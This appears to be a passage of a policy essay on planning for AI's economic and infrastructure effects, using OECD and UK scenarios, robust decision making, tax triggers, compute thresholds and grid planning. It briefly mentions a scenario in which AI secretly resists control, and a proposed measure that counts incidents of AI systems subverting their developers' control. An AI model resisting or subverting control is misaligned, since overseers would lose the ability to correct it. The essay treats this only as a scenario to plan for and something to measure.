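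| OECD scenario | AI in 2030 | Software tasks done at 50% success | In hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Much like the systems of 2025 | 4 hours | 4.6 |
| Progress slows | A useful assistant on well-defined tasks | 2 days | 48 |
| Progress continues | Does many month-long professional tasks on a computer | 24 days | 576 |
| Progress accelerates | Matches or beats people at most mental tasks | over a month | over 730 |

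The last column is needed because the paper counts a month as 43,830 minutes, which makes each day 24 hours of work. Its 24 days are therefore about 14 weeks of full-time work.

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) covers society as well as technology. For its first set of scenarios, built in 2023, the office chose five uncertainties that were both influential and hard to predict. It combined two extremes of each to get 32 combinations and removed the implausible ones, leaving 13. Experts then voted for the five most varied and informative. The June 2026 update treats job losses as a sixth uncertainty, separate from adoption, and scores each scenario from 1 to 5.

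| UK scenario | Capability | Spread of access | Security | Adoption | Job losses | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

In the Slow Burn scenario, AI progress slows, AI shares fall in 2028, and most firms give AI little autonomy. In Open Frontier, progress also slows, but cheap models that anyone can download spread widely, and so do cyberattacks. In Augmented Growth, AI can do most remote work, but people stay in charge and real wages rise. In Transformation Economy, AI is equally capable but replaces workers, and half of those replaced find no new job. Profits go abroad, so growth falls as unemployment rises. In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at almost everything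 and secretly resists control. The economy grows rapidly, but unemployment is above recession levels.

The Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios have the same capability score but would have opposite effects on a budget. A ministry can't tell from a forecast of AI capabilities which one it is heading for.

AI progress has already passed the OECD's slowest scenario, in which time horizons stall at 4.6 hours. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 reached 5.3 hours in late 2025, before the paper was published in February 2026. By November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours. Even the accelerating scenario, starting from GPT-5 in August 2025, gives only about 11 hours by that date. METR has changed its tasks, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is large. If horizons now doubled only every seven months, they would still pass the "slows" scenario's 2030 figure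 by mid-2027.

The UK's slower scenarios also look dated on mathematics. In them, AI in 2030 supports scientific advances but struggles to produce new insights, yet AI helped settle two Millennium Prize problems in 2026. The fastest scenario, Take-Off, begins in 2029, but Lifland and colleagues now expect AI to make human AI researchers obsolete in 2027.

Adoption and jobs have not changed nearly as much. The office reports that about one in four UK firms uses AI, and that fewer than a third of employees at those firms do. In late 2026, AI is therefore very capable but only modestly adopted. None of the five scenarios describes this situation, although the Government Office for Science acknowledges that it could occur. When the UK health department adapted the scenarios, it assumed advanced AI and kept only the last three. A finance ministry that did the same would have no scenario in which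 AI is advanced but the economy barely changes, so it should add one.

### Searching for the futures in which a plan fails

Neither set of scenarios comes with probabilities, and five futures are too few to reveal every weakness in a budget. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed a four-step method for problems like this, called robust decision making.

1. List the possible policies, the things nobody can predict and the result that would count as failure.
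2. Simulate each policy in many futures, often hundreds or thousands, that combine the unpredictable things in different ways.
3. Look for conditions that the failures have in common.
4. Revise the policies to cope with those conditions, then run them again.

In robust decision making, planners identify the important scenarios at the end of the analysis by finding the conditions under which the plan fails, whereas scenario planners choose their scenarios at the start. They can find these conditions without agreeing on probabilities, then ask how likely the conditions would have to be to justify a different policy.

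### The finance ministry's payroll tax

The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected rapid AI progress to cut labour-force participation from 62% to 55% by 2050. If the adult population, the unemployment rate and average pay stayed the same, the payroll tax base would shrink by 7/62, or about 11%. Extra spending on benefits could exceed the lost tax. Each dollar of lost wages costs the US government about 14 cents in payroll tax, while a benefit worth 30% of a person's former pay would cost 30 cents.

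It would be a mistake to subtract a fall in labour's share of income on top of that 11%. Total wages are the number of workers times their average pay, but they are also

total wages = output × labour's share of output

so a fall in participation at unchanged pay already lowers labour's share unless output falls too. The ministry should use this equation for the size of the tax base, and participation for the number of people who need support.

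Over ten years, the equation gives a larger wage base under rapid progress than under slow progress, even though labour's share falls further. If the economists' growth forecasts for 2025–2029 held until 2036, rapid progress would bring growth of 3.3% a year and a labour share of about 50%, down from the survey's 55.5% in 2025. The wage base would be 24% larger than today after inflation. Under slow progress, with 2.0% growth and a 54% share, it would be 19% larger. The danger is that the share falls without the growth, as in Transformation Economy. With 1% growth and a 45% share, the base would be 10% smaller than today.

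Suppose payroll taxes pay for commitments that grow 1.8% a year after inflation, in line with CBO's growth forecast, and that revenue just covers them today. The ministry could compare three policies:

- **Keep the payroll tax** as it is.
- **Replace half of it** with a tax that grows with total output, roughly as a value added tax does.
- **Add a spending rule** to the half-and-half tax, which limits growth in the commitments to 0.5% a year whenever output grows by 2% or less.

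The table gives the lowest labour share in 2036 at which revenue would still cover the commitments.

| Growth per year | Keep the payroll tax | Replace half | Replace half, with spending rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | fails even at 55.5% | fails even at 55.5% | 50% |
| 2% | 54% | 53% | 40% |
| 3% | 49% | 43% | 43% |
| 4% | 45% | 34% | 34% |

Combining these four growth rates with labour shares of 54%, 51%, 48% and 45% makes 16 futures. The payroll tax alone fails in ten of them, the mixed tax in seven and the mixed tax with the spending rule in two. A real study would run far more futures and also vary unemployment, interest rates and migration, but these 16 are enough to show that changing the tax protects the budget against a falling labour share and does little against slow growth.

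Both remaining failures combine 1% growth with a share of 48% or less. Taxing profits would help less than it seems to, because in Transformation Economy many of the profits are abroad. The spending rule also has a serious drawback, because it restricts support just when people are losing work. In the next round, the ministry could exempt unemployment benefits from the rule and calculate how much extra borrowing that would require.

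The mixed tax has an advantage even if labour's share never falls. Karger and colleagues cite researchers who argue that tax systems favour automation, because firms can deduct the cost of machines while governments tax wages. They also cite a model in which productivity grows more than 18% a year and wages collapse. If output grew that fast for ten years, the new tax alone would bring in 2.6 times today's payroll revenue.

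### What makes a trigger usable

The ministry could pass the law now and delay the tax change until a trigger occurs. This works only if anyone can check the measurement behind the trigger, the people affected can't easily manipulate it, and a named official has to act on it by a fixed date.

The trigger also has to come early enough. For a quantity that is falling, a simple rule is

trigger level = failure level + yearly fall × years needed to act

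With growth of 2.5% a year, the payroll tax is not enough on its own if labour's share drops below 51.8%. In the economists' forecast for rapid progress, the share falls about 0.7 points a year until 2030. If it takes a year to confirm the data and two to change the tax, the trigger for changing it should be a labour share of 51.8 + 0.7 × 3 = 53.9%, which is 1.6 points below the survey's starting value. With growth of 2%, the same calculation puts the trigger at 56.5%. That is above today's share, so a ministry that expects slow growth should start changing the tax now.

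### A threshold in the law and one inside a company

Under the EU's AI Act, using more than 10^25 FLOP of compute to train a general-purpose model triggers a presumption that the model poses systemic risk. The developer then has to assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

Compute meets some of the requirements well. Developers can estimate it before training starts, which gives regulators early notice, and it is hard to hide entirely because large training runs produce large bills. But a fixed compute threshold covers more models as training runs grow. When negotiators agreed on the threshold in December 2023, GPT-4 was one of very few models above it. Epoch AI counted more than 30 by mid-2025. If the largest training runs grow 5× a year, a developer whose runs are a tenth as big crosses any fixed threshold about 17 months after the leader.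 If the largest run of 2030 uses 10^29 FLOP, the current threshold will be one ten-thousandth of that.

The threshold also misses increasingly capable models over time. Hobbs and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Three more years at that rate would cut it 23-fold, so a model trained with less than 5 × 10^23 FLOP could match one that once needed 10^25. Developers can also improve a model's performance by letting it compute for longer when it answers, which doesn't count as training compute.

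The European Commission can change the compute threshold and designate models below it, so the law can adapt, but only if officials act. Alternatively, the law could cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest known run. That would keep the list short, but a model that is still dangerous could drop off it when a rival trains a much larger one. Regulators would probably do best to use compute to choose which models to test, then use the results to decide which rules apply.

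Some AI companies have set their own thresholds for how much AI speeds up AI research. These are closer to the real worry, but outsiders can rarely check them. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report drew on internal research tests, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR considered the survey weak evidence, partly because of its sample size and how its questions were framed. It also thought the report's argument overlooked the chance that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it.

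In November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Counting expectations has the advantage of triggering the threshold early, but it also lets the company decide when that happens, using a forecast nobody else can inspect. METR later estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, but it needed weeks of access that the company could have refused. A government shouldn't tie a law to such a threshold unless it has its own right to see the evidence.

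### Measuring the automation of AI research

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 measures that would give governments some of that evidence. They recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps publishing only industry-wide totals, and suggest four measures as promising candidates:

- how far companies use AI in high-stakes decisions
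- incidents in which AI systems subvert their developers' control
- how companies divide their compute between uses
- capital's share of research spending, which should rise if chips replace researchers

No single measure is reliable. For example, capital's share would also rise if memory chips became more expensive. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest reading the measures together. If companies used AI for more important decisions while reviewers found more defects in its work, the gap between the oversight companies need and the oversight they achieve would probably be widening. Measures such as the number of researchers and how they spend their time would help show whether people still do the work. Outside groups can already estimate headcounts and compute use from public sources.

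One company could automate most of its research while industry-wide figures hardly changed. The first company to do so is the one a government most needs to know about, so officials should see each company's figures, even if the public sees only the total.

### The ministry's triggers

The ministry can now attach a policy to each kind of evidence. The numbers are illustrative. The labour-share trigger applies the 1.6-point fall to the official US figure for nonfarm businesses, which was 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026.

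| Evidence | Trigger | What happens | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential reports on AI research | Capital's share and AI's role in high-stakes decisions both rise for a year at two companies | New budget scenarios within three months | Head of the AI regulator |
| Jobs for young workers in exposed occupations | Gap with other occupations reaches 25%, from 19% in June 2026 | Retraining grants open | Labour minister |
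| Labour's share of output | Four-quarter average below 51.1% | The mixed tax starts two years later | Chief statistician certifies, finance minister acts |
| Economic growth | Three-year average of 2% or less | The spending rule applies | Head of the budget office |

The triggers are listed roughly in the order they should occur, and the earlier ones lead to cheaper actions. Retraining grants make sense even when the evidence is uncertain, because displaced workers need help whether or not AI took their jobs. There is some evidence that such help works. Karger and colleagues cite a study which found that US assistance for workers displaced by trade shortened their unemployment by 1.26 quarters on average and raised their total earnings by more than $18,000.

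The table omits benchmark scores because they overstate how well AI does real work, and because the level of a time horizon is much less certain than its doubling time. If the ministry wants a benchmark trigger, it should use a change in the doubling time, and the trigger should lead to a review at most.

### Electricity grids

Electricity planners can use compute forecasts far more directly than a finance ministry can. They can calculate the load by multiplying the number of chips by the power each one draws and adding the power for cooling, without having to guess who will adopt AI or lose their jobs. They can also see large sites under construction about two years before they open.

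Hobbs and colleagues put average US electricity consumption at 477 gigawatts. At that level, the economists' forecasts of AI's share in 2030 amount to about 11 gigawatts under slow progress, 23 under moderate progress and 35 under rapid progress. The country could supply any of these amounts, but the difficulty is supplying enough power in one region, because a single training run in 2030 might draw about 6 gigawatts and developers may not spread it across several regions.

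Grid planners sometimes have to prepare for AI's power demand further ahead than they can reliably forecast it. A new connection takes seven to ten years in some cities. If AI's power use grew 1.5× a year for ten years, it would rise 58-fold, and a starting load of 10 gigawatts would end up larger than all US consumption today. Planners can handle this uncertainty by spending in stages: they secure routes and permits for the high case, order transformers for the middle one and build lines only when customers commit. The trigger for building should be signed contracts with large deposits rather than connection requests, because a developer can ask several utilities to supply the same project and then build it once.

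### When flexibility becomes delay

Critics object that adaptive plans give governments an excuse to do nothing. A minister who dislikes a tax can always ask for another quarter of data, and the minister who set the trigger will often have left office by the time it matters. AI makes the problem worse because, as Chan and colleagues point out, institutions already take years to respond to a new technology and may not speed up when AI research does.

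The objection is right about plans that only promise to review the evidence. A better plan makes action the default, so that delay requires a public decision. Parliament passes the mixed tax now, and the tax takes effect two years after the chief statistician certifies that the trigger has been met, unless parliament votes to stop it. The United States does something similar with extended unemployment benefits, which begin in a state when its unemployment rate passes a set level. The plan should also say what happens if someone stops publishing the data or changes the definition, so that nobody can quietly disable a trigger.

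Automatic rules can go wrong too. If labour's share fell below 51.1% because chipmakers had an exceptional year, the tax would change for no good reason. The two-year gap leaves time to notice the mistake, and a later parliament can repeal the law. Some measures are cheap and take a long time to prepare, so they shouldn't wait for any trigger. They include confidential reporting by AI companies, the standby tax law itself and permits for power lines.

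Expert panels and growth models helped most with the tax decision because they supplied the ranges for growth and labour's share of income. Official indicators supplied most of the triggers. Compute forecasts were directly useful for electricity and for choosing which models to regulate. Models of AI research gave the ministry a reason to prepare its laws early, but no numbers to put in them. Benchmarks showed that the slowest scenarios were out of date, but provided almost no information about the ministry's revenue.
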